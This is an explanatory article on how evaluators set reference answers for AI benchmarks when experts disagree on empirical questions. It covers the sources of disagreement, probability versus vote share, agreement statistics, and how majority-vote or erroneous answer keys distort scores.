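# Setting reference answers for AI evaluations on empirical questions that experts dispute

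## Reference answers, and why experts disagree about facts

An evaluation of an AI system works much like a school exam. The organisers give the system a fixed set of questions, compare each answer with a *reference answer* they prepared beforehand, and compute a score from the results. The full set of reference answers is the *answer key*, and the most common score, accuracy, is the fraction of questions on which the system's answer matches the key. This is simple for a question like the boiling point of ethanol, because any handbook gives 78 °C and an answer that doesn't match that figure is wrong.

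Many questions have no handbook entry, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia or whether a rise in the minimum wage put teenagers out of work. For these, the organisers usually ask people with the right training and use the most common reply as the reference answer. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators assume that each question has one correct or preferred answer and, where judgment enters, openly or tacitly use a majority label as that answer. The resulting score looks exactly like the ethanol score, but its meaning depends on how much the majority knew.

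A *disputed question* has a factual answer, but qualified experts who know the evidence disagree about what it is. The boiling point of ethanol is not a disputed question, because no competent chemist contests it. "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" is not one either, because it is a question of value. Two economists could accept every number about jobs and wages and still answer differently if one cared more about the workers who get a raise and the other about those who lose their jobs.

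A dispute that looks like one about measurement can be about values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports on experts who rated AI replies to people seeking mental health support, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scale. On the handling of boundaries, one expert gave 92% of the replies a 2, while another spread ratings over 3, 4 and 5. The paper attributes the gap to a stance on what an AI must disclaim, not to confusion about the scale. A rough test for a value dispute is to ask what discovery would make the two experts agree. A perfect experiment on two identical regions could in principle settle how the minimum wage affects jobs, but no discovery about patients would settle what an AI ought to disclaim.

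### Where the disagreement comes from

The most obvious cause of disagreement is missing evidence. Nobody can observe how many teenagers would have had jobs if the minimum wage had not changed, so every estimate relies on a comparison with another place or time. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, note that published estimates of the effect on affected workers' employment range from strongly negative to strongly positive. In medicine, too, Elangovan and colleagues list a lack of scientific data on some conditions among the causes of disagreement, along with a lack of time.

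More data would help with that, but experts can also disagree about how to analyse the same data. The largest demonstrations come from "many-analysts" studies, in which organisers give many research teams the same dataset and question. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 161 researchers in 73 teams test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. All teams received yearly immigration figures and survey answers on six such policies from 31 countries, gathered in up to five waves between 1985 and 2016. To discourage teams from favouring particular results, the organisers made everyone who finished a co-author whatever their team found, and had each team submit its analysis plan before running its models. The researchers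 were also experienced, and 83% had taught courses on data analysis.

Seventy-one teams produced numerical estimates, from 1,253 statistical models. Slightly more than half of the estimates did not differ significantly from zero. A quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive. The teams also stated what they concluded, and since some drew separate conclusions for the stock of immigrants and for the yearly change, there were 89 conclusions in all:

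| Conclusion about the hypothesis | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 54 | 60.7% |
| Supported | 23 | 25.8% |
| Not testable with these data | 12 | 13.5% |

(The article prints 28.5% for the middle row, which looks like two swapped digits.) Breznau and colleagues then tried to predict the estimates from 107 coded analytic decisions and the researchers' characteristics. About 95% of the variance remained unexplained, and neither expertise nor prior belief was significantly associated with the results.

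Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, argues that this is less worrying than it seems. With two measures of immigration and six policies, the teams were testing several hypotheses at once, so identical results would have been surprising. Much of the variation also lay between models from the same team, and most estimates fell in a narrow band around zero. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce the situation in which social scientists normally work, with a given hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for it, rather than find the best test of the hypothesis. Both points can be right. An organiser who wrote "the hypothesis is false" into an answer key would be marking down the considered conclusion in about a quarter of the cases, partly because the question was imprecise.

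Loose wording probably explains much of the disagreement in an earlier, more famous study. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many analysts, one data set*, asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The estimates ran from an odds ratio of 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds), and 20 of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. But "more likely" might mean more red cards per match or more red cards for the same foul. When Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, defined precisely what they were estimating and reanalysed the data, the results varied only within a narrow range. Single words can also cause disagreement. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting,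 includes the claim that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts who have read the same speeches may still disagree about whether enough states have said this to count as "most".

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) is a better guide to how often analysts disagree than one dramatic question, because it took a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts rework one claim from each. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original study within a tight tolerance. Yet 74% reached the same conclusion, 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found the opposite. At least for the kind of claims published in those fields, reanalysis changes the exact result much more often than the direction of the effect.

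A choice of method often rests on an assumption about how the world works. Kowall, Ahrenfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, gave 16 groups the same European health survey and asked whether marital status influences heart disease and stroke. Estimates of the risk for never-married people, relative to married people living with their partner, ranged from 0.72 to 1.31. The groups used 14 different sets of adjustment variables. For example, an analyst who thinks smokers are less likely to marry will adjust for smoking to compare like with like, while one who thinks marriage makes people quit will not, because quitting is then part of the effect. Three groups drew diagrams of their causal assumptions, which differed considerably.

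Those assumptions don't explain the whole spread. When Kowall and colleagues swapped in each group's adjustment variables, holding everything else fixed and following healthy people over time, the estimate moved only between 1.10 and 1.16. Switching from that design to a snapshot of who was already ill moved it from 1.10 to 0.76. The word "incidence" in the question was meant to signal that analysts should follow people over time, but six of the 16 groups worked wholly or partly from snapshots.

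Outsiders tend to suspect first that experts disagree because of their interests, but researchers working from the same data dispute the evidence for this. Borjas and Breznau reexamined the immigration experiment, whose participants had stated beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. They report that anti-immigration teams found more negative effects and pro-immigration teams more positive ones. After adjustment, the gap between the two camps equals a move from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates, though the unadjusted averages hardly differ. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, object that the coding of one variable effectively removed 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the pattern, and that the effect loses statistical significance once those estimates are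 restored. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, say the charge of a coding error is false.

In a separate study, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) found that economists' published results in several policy fields correlate with their predicted political leanings. The results they collected included estimates of minimum-wage effects. They say they cannot rule out every other explanation. Given this evidence, it seems sensible to ask experts to declare their interests, but not to assume that an expert's politics explains their estimates.

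### What a reference answer can stand for

Suppose a patient has a rare disease whose early symptoms are identical to those of a common one. A doctor who says "almost certainly the common disease" has read the evidence correctly and is wrong about the patient. Should an AI system that gives the same reply get the mark? It depends on what the reference answer is supposed to represent, and there are at least three candidates:

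- *The truth*: what this patient in fact has.
- *The estimate that the evidence best supports*: here, a high probability of the common disease.
- *The spread of expert opinion*: how many doctors, shown these symptoms, would name each disease.

Most people want the answer to a factual question to be true. On a disputed question nobody can yet look up the truth, so the realistic aim is usually the best-supported estimate, while a panel of experts directly supplies the spread of opinion. Results mislead when organisers collect one of these three and report it as another. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) makes this point about specialists who label bone marrow cells and sometimes disagree on what they see. A system that scores 94% against their labels agrees with the labels 94% of the time, but does not necessarily match clinical reality that often.

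Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, describes a case where the official answer does not represent most of the people who supplied it. Five annotators tagged the emotions in a Reddit comment, and no two chose the same set of tags. The final dataset kept any tag that at least two people had chosen, which left "approval", though three of the five had not picked it. For subjective material like this, Kucharski suggests that a model might reproduce one named expert's judgments, reproduce the consensus, or predict the whole distribution of judgments. These targets are all facts about people, whereas a disputed empirical question also concerns a fact about the world. In Francis Galton's 1907 account of a livestock competition, the average guess for an ox's weight was 1,197 pounds, and the scales showed 1,198. When experts dispute a question, no such measurement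 is available to check their answers.

### Probability, vote share and agreement

A *probability* is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how confident someone is that a statement is true. An economist who gives 0.8 to "the wage rise reduced employment" is as confident in it as they would be of drawing a red ball at random from a bag of 80 red balls and 20 white ones. The wage rise either reduced employment or it didn't, so the 0.8 describes the economist's uncertainty, and new evidence should change it.

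*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out true. About 70% of the statements to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 turn out true. Checking this takes many statements with known outcomes. The outcomes of disputed questions become known late or never, so evaluators have to measure an expert's calibration on other questions. A well-calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "0.3" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

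A *vote share*, the fraction of a panel that chooses an answer, is also a number between 0 and 1, and people readily mistake it for a probability. Suppose ten geologists study the same survey of a field and each puts the probability of oil at 0.6. If the organiser accepts only yes or no, all ten say yes, so the vote share is 100% even though none of them thinks the probability is above 0.6.

The error can run the other way too. Give ten geologists a separate survey each, and suppose that each of them is right 70% of the time, whether or not there is oil, with errors that are independent of one another. Seven say yes and three say no. If oil was as likely as not to begin with, the odds in its favour are now

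$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{7-3} \approx 30 \text{ to } 1,$$

a probability of about 0.97 from a vote share of 70%. Had all ten worked from a single survey, the same split would justify nothing like 0.97, because the ten votes would not be ten separate pieces of evidence. Turning votes into a probability takes information about how accurate the voters are and how much their evidence overlaps, and the vote count contains neither.

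People who build answer keys often report how far their experts agree. For a panel and a single question, the *agreement rate* is the fraction that chose the most common answer. For two raters and many questions, *percentage agreement* is the share of questions on which they gave the same answer, and it can flatter them badly when one answer is rare. Say two radiologists read the same 100 X-rays, each reports pneumonia on 10, and they coincide on 4 of those. They also agree on 84 negatives, which makes 88% agreement. But two people who each handed out ten positives at random would agree about 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

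$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.33,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Neither figure measures correctness. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) likewise says that statistics on disagreements between graders of AI systems cannot show which verdict is right. Such statistics can, however, set limits on accuracy. If two experts answer 100 yes-or-no questions and agree on 80, exactly one of them is wrong on each of the other 20, so their average accuracy is at most 90%. It could be as low as 10% if they are both wrong on all 80. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) proposes requiring anyone who publishes an answer key built on disagreeing experts to report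 what the disagreements imply about the experts' minimum competence.

### Five economists

One invented example will serve throughout. Five economists consider whether a given rise in the minimum wage cut teenage employment by more than 1%, compared with what it would have been without the rise. (A real question would also fix the region, the ages and the period.) Each gives a probability that the answer is yes:

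| Economist | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If the organiser had asked only for a yes or no, A, B and C would presumably have said yes, giving a vote share of 60%. That figure would not distinguish A, who is nearly sure, from C, who is only just leaning towards yes. The five numbers preserve this difference, but the several ways of combining them into one probability do not all give the same result.

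## Sorting the disputed questions before writing the key

Before combining the five economists' probabilities, the organiser should find out why they differ. Economist E may have misread the question, in which case E should correct the estimate, or may know of a study that the other four missed, in which case they should reconsider theirs. Averaging the five numbers without checking would hide either problem.

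An organiser can do most of the sorting with five checks: asking the same expert again, rewording the question, giving everyone the same evidence, asking each expert what finding would change their mind, and asking for the fact separately from the recommendation. For example, suppose the organiser asks five neurologists, "Is drug X better than drug Y for migraine?" Three answer X and two answer Y.

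### Asking the same expert again

A few weeks later the organiser repeats the question without showing anyone their earlier answer. One neurologist switches from Y to X and explains that she had misread a column in a results table, so the organiser corrects her answer. If she couldn't explain the switch, it would be better to record her as undecided than to keep her latest answer. The organiser should ask all five again, because rechecking only the minority would catch mistakes on only one side.

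How often experts contradict themselves depends heavily on the task. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, Jackson, Frederick and colleagues (2016) had pathologists read the same 60 breast specimens twice, at least nine months apart. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the pathologists matched their own earlier reading only 53% of the time on specimens with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer). In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists judged whether the level of a protein in tumour samples passed a cutoff. They matched their own earlier score 95.9% of the time at one cutoff and 91.4% at another, but they scored the samples on two days of a training programme, so some may have remembered their first answers.

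Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, argue for measuring this self-agreement alongside the usual agreement between people. The comparison is informative. Suppose two experts hold the same opinion on every yes-or-no question, but each carelessly gives the opposite answer one time in ten. Each would repeat their own answer on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²), and the two would also agree with each other on 82%. If experts agree with one another about as often as they agree with themselves, there is little sign of a lasting dispute. Now suppose they agree with each other on only 60%. If $d$ is the share of questions on which their opinions really differ, then

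$$0.82(1-d) + 0.18\,d = 0.60,$$

which makes $d$ about a third.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a more general version. They write the answer of expert $i$ to question $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the true answer, $\beta_j$ is error that comes from the question itself, $\rho_i$ is the expert's lasting tendency and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is passing error from things like tiredness. Without a second occasion, a passing error looks the same as a settled opinion about that one question. Repetition has a limit too. Since $\mu_j$ and $\beta_j$ both belong to the question, wording that misleads every expert in the same way will produce the same wrong answer from all of them, as many times as the organiser asks.

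Asking annotators for their reasons can expose mistakes without the wait. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. They wrote 1,933 explanations for 500 items, then reviewed their own explanations and each other's. Apparent differences of opinion often turned out to involve plain errors.

### Fixing the question and sharing the evidence

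After the misread column is corrected, four neurologists say X and one says Y. The organiser asks what each of them meant by "better". The four meant fewer days with migraine, and the fifth meant fewer side effects. The organiser can fix this by splitting the question so that each new one names the patients, the doses, a single outcome and a period. One of the new questions could be "In adults with chronic migraine, at standard doses, which drug leaves patients with fewer migraine days over 12 weeks?" If the answer could change as new trials appear, the question also needs a date.

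Loose wording caused much of the trouble in the red-card study, and it affects AI systems as well as people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 language models with a human coder whose labels the researchers had set aside. The models agreed with that coder on about 89% of the texts that other humans found clear, but on only 66% of the ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed more among themselves on the texts that divided humans. An organiser could therefore try a draft question on several models before paying any experts, and recheck the wording where the models disagree. Disagreement could equally mean that the question is hard, so it is only a reason to reread the wording.

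Next, the organiser gives everyone the same folder of trials and finds that one neurologist had not seen the most recent one. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes how a real panel behaved when given the same evidence. The disputed question was whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice causes breast cancer in humans. Of the seven experts, three read each of 24 research papers. They filled in a form that broke the question into criteria, such as whether a paper showed an association between the virus and the disease in a population. They marked each criterion as fulfilled, refuted, uncertain or not examined, and did not have to settle the whole question.

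When the three experts had the same pages and narrow questions in front of them, they rarely contradicted each other outright. In 336 sets of multiple-choice answers, experts directly contradicted each other in only four (1.2%), and all three chose different options in 26 (7.7%). Across all the question types that the researchers counted, at least two of the three matched in 83.2% of cases, but on any yes-or-no item two out of three people must match. A chance-corrected measure similar to kappa was only 0.34 for the multiple-choice answers. Agreeing about what one paper shows is also easier than agreeing about whether the virus causes cancer.

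The part of the form that let experts tick any number of reasons for a verdict failed, because some ticked "Appropriate methodology/tools" where others ticked the opposite. The researchers attributed this to confusion about the question type and dropped those items from the rest of the analysis, which is the right way to treat a badly built question.

### Finding the disputes that remain

All five neurologists have read the same trials and agree that patients taking X have fewer migraine days over 12 weeks and that more patients stop taking it because of side effects. They disagree about whether its advantage lasts a year, because every trial ended sooner. The organiser asks each of them what finding would change their mind. One names a year-long trial, and another evidence that similar drugs keep working. Both are findings about the world that nobody has yet, so the dispute is real, and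 the organiser records a probability from each expert. If an expert names a finding that already exists, the organiser should get it.

An expert may also say that no finding would make a difference, out of stubbornness or because the dispute is about values. To find out which, the organiser asks separately "What does the drug do?" and "Would you prescribe it first?" Neurologists who agree on the first may still differ on the second. The original question has now come apart into pieces that need different treatment:

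| Cause of disagreement | In the migraine example | What the organiser does |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A misread column | Corrects the answer |
| Ambiguous question | Two meanings of "better" | Splits the question and dates it |
| Unequal evidence | A trial one expert had not seen | Shares the trial and asks again |
| Real factual dispute | Whether the benefit lasts a year | Keeps the answers as a distribution |
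| Value dispute | Which drug to prescribe first | Removes the item, or labels it as a survey of recommendations |

### How far the sources of disagreement can be traced

The migraine example is easy to sort because it is invented. Borgohain and Mariathas tried something similar with real data from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. In the part they analysed, a physician reads a conversation, an AI system's reply and one criterion for a good reply, then marks whether the reply meets it. Each combination of conversation, reply and criterion is a case. The data contain 60,896 marks by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, with 34 criteria. Exactly two physicians graded most cases, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

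To see what drives the marks, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a mixed model, which estimates how much of the variation in a set of numbers goes with each of several groupings:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician gave the mark | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the mark was for | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician's share is small, so a few unusually harsh or lenient graders don't explain the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

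Disagreement between physicians accounts for roughly 60% of the variance in their marks. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the whole 81.8% remainder as noise in judgment, made up of physicians' particular reactions to particular cases and passing inconsistency. But their model has no term for the case, so the remainder also includes ordinary differences between good and bad replies, on which physicians agree. The 60% is a rough estimate from the published figures. Two graders of the same case differ about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no marks half of that rate, 0.11, is the variance within cases, out of a total variance of 0.18.

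They also modelled the disagreements directly, but most attempts to explain them failed. The criterion the physicians were applying accounted for 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Disagreement did not differ reliably between any two of 26 medical specialties. A classifier given the full text of each case predicted disagreement no better than chance.

Physicians had separately tagged 8,526 cases by the kind of uncertainty in the conversation. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of those where the medicine itself was uncertain. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, and the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times those for cases with no uncertainty. The graders were judging whether a reply met a criterion, and two physicians with different views on a treatment can both see that a reply mentions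 the uncertainty. The low rate for uncertain medicine therefore doesn't mean that physicians agree about it. The results do suggest that question writers should fill in missing details before looking for better experts, although nobody has yet tested on these cases whether that lowers disagreement.

Even the tags, the strongest single feature, explained only 3.4% of the variation. No physician graded the same case twice, so it is unknown how much of the rest came from physicians' momentary inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas make repeat grading their first priority for future work.

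### When experts rate quality

The value disputes in the table are hardest to spot when they are inside a rating scale. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, the source of section 1's example about boundaries, has the fullest account of one. Three certified psychiatrists each rated 360 replies by four AI models to invented messages from people in distress. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, discussing what each score should mean and comparing practice ratings.

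The study measures reliability with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than between the raters. For a single rater it ran from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and conventional guidelines call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging helps, at a predictable rate. If one rater has reliability $r$, the mean of $k$ raters has

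$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

The pooled ICC of 0.269 rises to 0.525 when the three psychiatrists' ratings are averaged. But a low ICC can also occur when the replies are much alike, because raters then have few differences to agree on. On average, a rating was about half a point from the panel's mean on the five-point scale, which seems less alarming.

Other medical panels show how much depends on the task:

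- In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated the overall quality of answers about diabetes, with an ICC of 0.272 for one rater.
- In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), the average of five experts reached 0.748 to 0.940 on different aspects of treatment advice. By the formula above, that is about 0.37 to 0.76 for one expert.
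- In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged only whether answers were correct, agreeing 84.1% of the time with a mean kappa of 0.612.

These figures come from different scales and materials, so they can't be ranked, but they show that medical experts don't always disagree this badly.

The usual remedy for a split panel is adjudication, in which the experts discuss an item until they agree on one answer. The mental-health study expects this to produce false consensus, because longer discussion might bring the ratings together through group conformity without improving anyone's judgment. From interviews held after the rating, it concludes that the psychiatrists had different clinical philosophies: one put avoiding harm first, one cared most about whether a person would go on to seek help, and one stressed cultural context.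 Adjudication would require somebody to give up a defensible philosophy. One psychiatrist also said, "There's no blood test for a good response," whereas adjudication assumes there is a correct answer that discussion can uncover.

This argument is persuasive for the boundaries factor, since what an AI system ought to disclaim is a question of values. It is weaker for the likelihood of harm, where the ICC was 0.161, because whether a reply makes a given person more likely to come to harm is a factual matter, even if nobody can measure it. One psychiatrist pointed out that raters have to imagine who receives the reply and may imagine different people. A description of the patient would reduce that ambiguity. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement was one-off error.

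The evidence for coherent philosophies also has a problem. The paper interprets the strictest psychiatrist's high scores on the two harm factors as a judgment that the replies were dangerous, consistent with their low scores elsewhere. But its description of the method says that 5 was the best score on every factor. If so, this psychiatrist found the replies less harmful than the other psychiatrists did.

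### Preserving disagreement or resolving it

The dispute over adjudication reflects a broader argument about what disagreement is. Many researchers who study language labelling think organisers should preserve it. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends this view to experts. It traces the view to Aroyo and Welty, who argued in 2015 that disagreement can reflect meaningful differences in interpretation, and to Davani and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that majority voting can erase important differences between annotators. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views "cannot all hold".

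Conflicting answers to a factual question cannot all be correct. If one neurologist says that X still beats Y after a year and another says that it doesn't, one of them is wrong, however experienced they both are. Accepting both answers as correct would give an AI system credit for a false statement.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, show how a small change in a question's wording can change which answers are correct. Their test contains 1,094 questions on which published sources conflict, and a system gets full credit only for giving every verified account. The best of 32 models did so on 52.4% of the questions. One item asks what birth date "was reported" for Mother Teresa, and the reference answer lists both 26 and 27 August 1910. Both dates are correct because the question is about reports, but if it had asked when she was born, at most one could be right.

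Those who want to preserve disagreement are right about interpretation, recommendations and reports of what people believe, where more than one answer can be acceptable. Their opponents are right that a factual question has one correct answer, but knowing that somebody is wrong doesn't reveal who. A majority vote would produce a key without resolving the question, so the organiser has good reason to keep the spread of answers on factual disputes too, as a record of uncertainty that later evidence should shrink. Asking for probabilities instead of verdicts also helps. Economists A and E, at 0.9 and 0.2, may both have weighed what they knew sensibly, whereas if they had answered "yes" and "no", one of them would simply be mistaken.

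*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) sensibly avoids classing variation as signal or noise in advance. An organiser can do the same only by keeping the original answers with a code for each expert. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one annotator named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, which could be mistaken for disagreement in the combined data. The same study treats "unclear" as a separate answer from "no" or a blank. The answer key should have a place for "unclear" too, because it is informative that an expert looked at the evidence and could not decide.

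## What a single correct answer does to the scores

After sorting, well-informed experts still disagree on some questions. If the organiser uses the majority's answer as the reference answer, the answer in the minimum-wage example is "yes", and economists D and E are marked wrong even though they may have weighed the evidence just as carefully. Elangovan and colleagues offer a simple model of how much such a key lowers an expert's score.

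### How well an expert can do

The model takes the majority answer as correct. It supposes that an expert from outside the panel agrees with the majority with probability $p$, independently from one question to the next. Elangovan and colleagues estimate $p$ by the agreement rate, so a 3–2 split gives 0.6. The expert's score then behaves like the number of heads from a biased coin. On $N$ questions with the same $p$, expected accuracy is $p$, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. The chance of at least $r$ correct answers is

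$$\sum_{k=r}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{N-k}.$$

| Chance of agreeing with the majority | 50 or more right out of 100 | 80 or more right out of 100 | 8 or more right out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a coin flip) | 0.54 | 0.0000000006 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.000016 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | nearly 1 | above 0.99 | 0.93 |

If all 100 questions split the panel 3–2, a fully competent expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of reaching 80%. Guessing on yes-or-no questions gives an expected score of 50%, whatever the agreement rate $p$. The expert's expected lead over a guesser is 40 points at $p = 0.9$ but only 10 points at $p = 0.6$.

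Elangovan and colleagues conclude that a test full of split questions may not distinguish experts from novices. Whether it can depends on the number of questions. A 10-point lead on a 100-question test is about 1.4 times its standard error and could easily arise by chance, but on 1,000 questions the same lead is about 4.5 times its standard error and is unlikely to arise by chance.

The agreement rate of a small panel also overstates $p$, because the majority is whichever side got more votes. If five people answer yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, they agree with their own majority about 69% of the time on average, but a sixth coin-flipper would match it 50% of the time. With a single expert, the agreement rate is always 100%, so it gives no information about $p$.

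For the same reason, it is unfair to compare an AI system with a member of the panel that wrote the key. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) used only cases that three dermatologists had reviewed, so that it could leave one dermatologist out of the key and compare the models with that dermatologist.

### When positive answers are rare

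If 1% of X-rays show pneumonia, a system that always says "no" is 99% accurate and useless. Evaluators therefore often report *F1*, which combines two other measures. *Precision* is the share of the system's positive answers that the key confirms. *Recall* is the share of the key's positives that the system finds. F1 is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

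Suppose the key marks a share $m$ of the questions as positive, and an expert agrees with it with probability $p$ on positives and negatives alike. Then Elangovan and colleagues' model gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{mp}{mp + (1-m)(1-p)}, \qquad \text{recall} = p, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2mp}{2mp + 1 - p}.$$

If the key marks 10 of 1,000 X-rays as pneumonia, an expert with $p = 0.9$ finds 9 of the 10 but also flags 99 of the 990 negatives. Precision is 9 out of 108, about 8%, and F1 is 0.15. If half the X-rays were positive, the same expert would have an F1 of 0.9. A low F1 on a rare condition can therefore come from the rarity as much as from lack of skill. The formula probably underestimates real doctors' F1, because they rarely see pneumonia in a clearly normal chest, so their $p$ should be higher on most negatives.

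### The chest X-ray test

Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection. A panel of five radiologists had labelled each image for nine findings, such as an enlarged heart, and their majority answer was used as the answer key. Three other radiologists and four AI models (three versions of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.1) answered the same yes-or-no questions. The three radiologists' accuracy, averaged over the findings, was 0.95 where the panel was unanimous and 0.63 where it split 3–2, close to the predicted 0.6.

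The clearest contrast with the AI models came from "support devices", meaning equipment such as tubes and pacemakers that shows up on the image:

| Panel vote | Images | Radiologists: F1 | Gemini 3: F1 | GPT-5.1: F1 | Radiologists: accuracy | Gemini 3: accuracy | GPT-5.1: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 4–1 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
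| 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The radiologists are far ahead on the unanimous images. Their F1 falls to 0.72 on the split images, while the four models average about 0.76, which makes the models look like the better readers. A test of only split images would have hidden a serious weakness in the models.

The models' small lead on the split images comes largely from the use of F1. In the key, 58% of those images are positive, so answering "yes" to every one would give an F1 of 0.73. The radiologists still score higher on accuracy. But with only 50 images, the standard error is about 7 points, so neither comparison is strong evidence.

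Other groups contain very few positive images. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 seems to match the radiologists across all 500 images, with an F1 of 0.66 against 0.68. Elangovan and colleagues point to the unanimous images, where it scores 0.35 against 0.70, but only six of those 162 images (3.7%) are positive. The accuracy gap is 7 points there and 6 points overall, so grouping by agreement reveals much less than the F1 scores suggest. For pneumonia, the 394 unanimous images include about two positives.

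Elangovan and colleagues also analysed MNLI, a language test with larger groups of questions. Five people labelled how the two sentences in each pair relate. The best and worst of four language models differed in accuracy by 20 points on 5,759 pairs where all five labellers agreed, and by 11 points on 1,599 pairs where only three agreed.

### When the key itself is wrong

So far we have assumed that the majority is right. The model's $p$ is the chance of agreeing with the panel, so it would be the same even if the panel were wrong about every patient. If the answer key contains mistakes, a system can lose marks for correct answers.

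Suppose that a key of yes-or-no answers is right on 85% of questions, and that a system is right on 95%, with errors unrelated to the key's. The system matches the key when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.95 \times 0.85 + 0.05 \times 0.15 = 0.815.$$

| System | Actual accuracy | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 85% |
| Right 95% of the time, independent errors | 95% | 81.5% |
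| Right 85% of the time, independent errors | 85% | 74.5% |
| Copies the panel's answers | 85% | 100% |

The worst system in the table, tied with one other, gets a perfect score.

If the organiser knows the key's error rates, some of this is reversible. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for human graders who make mistakes. Let $s$ be the chance that they accept a correct answer, $\alpha$ the chance that they accept a wrong one, $\theta$ the system's actual accuracy and $r$ its score. Then

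$$r = s\theta + \alpha(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{r - \alpha}{s - \alpha}.$$

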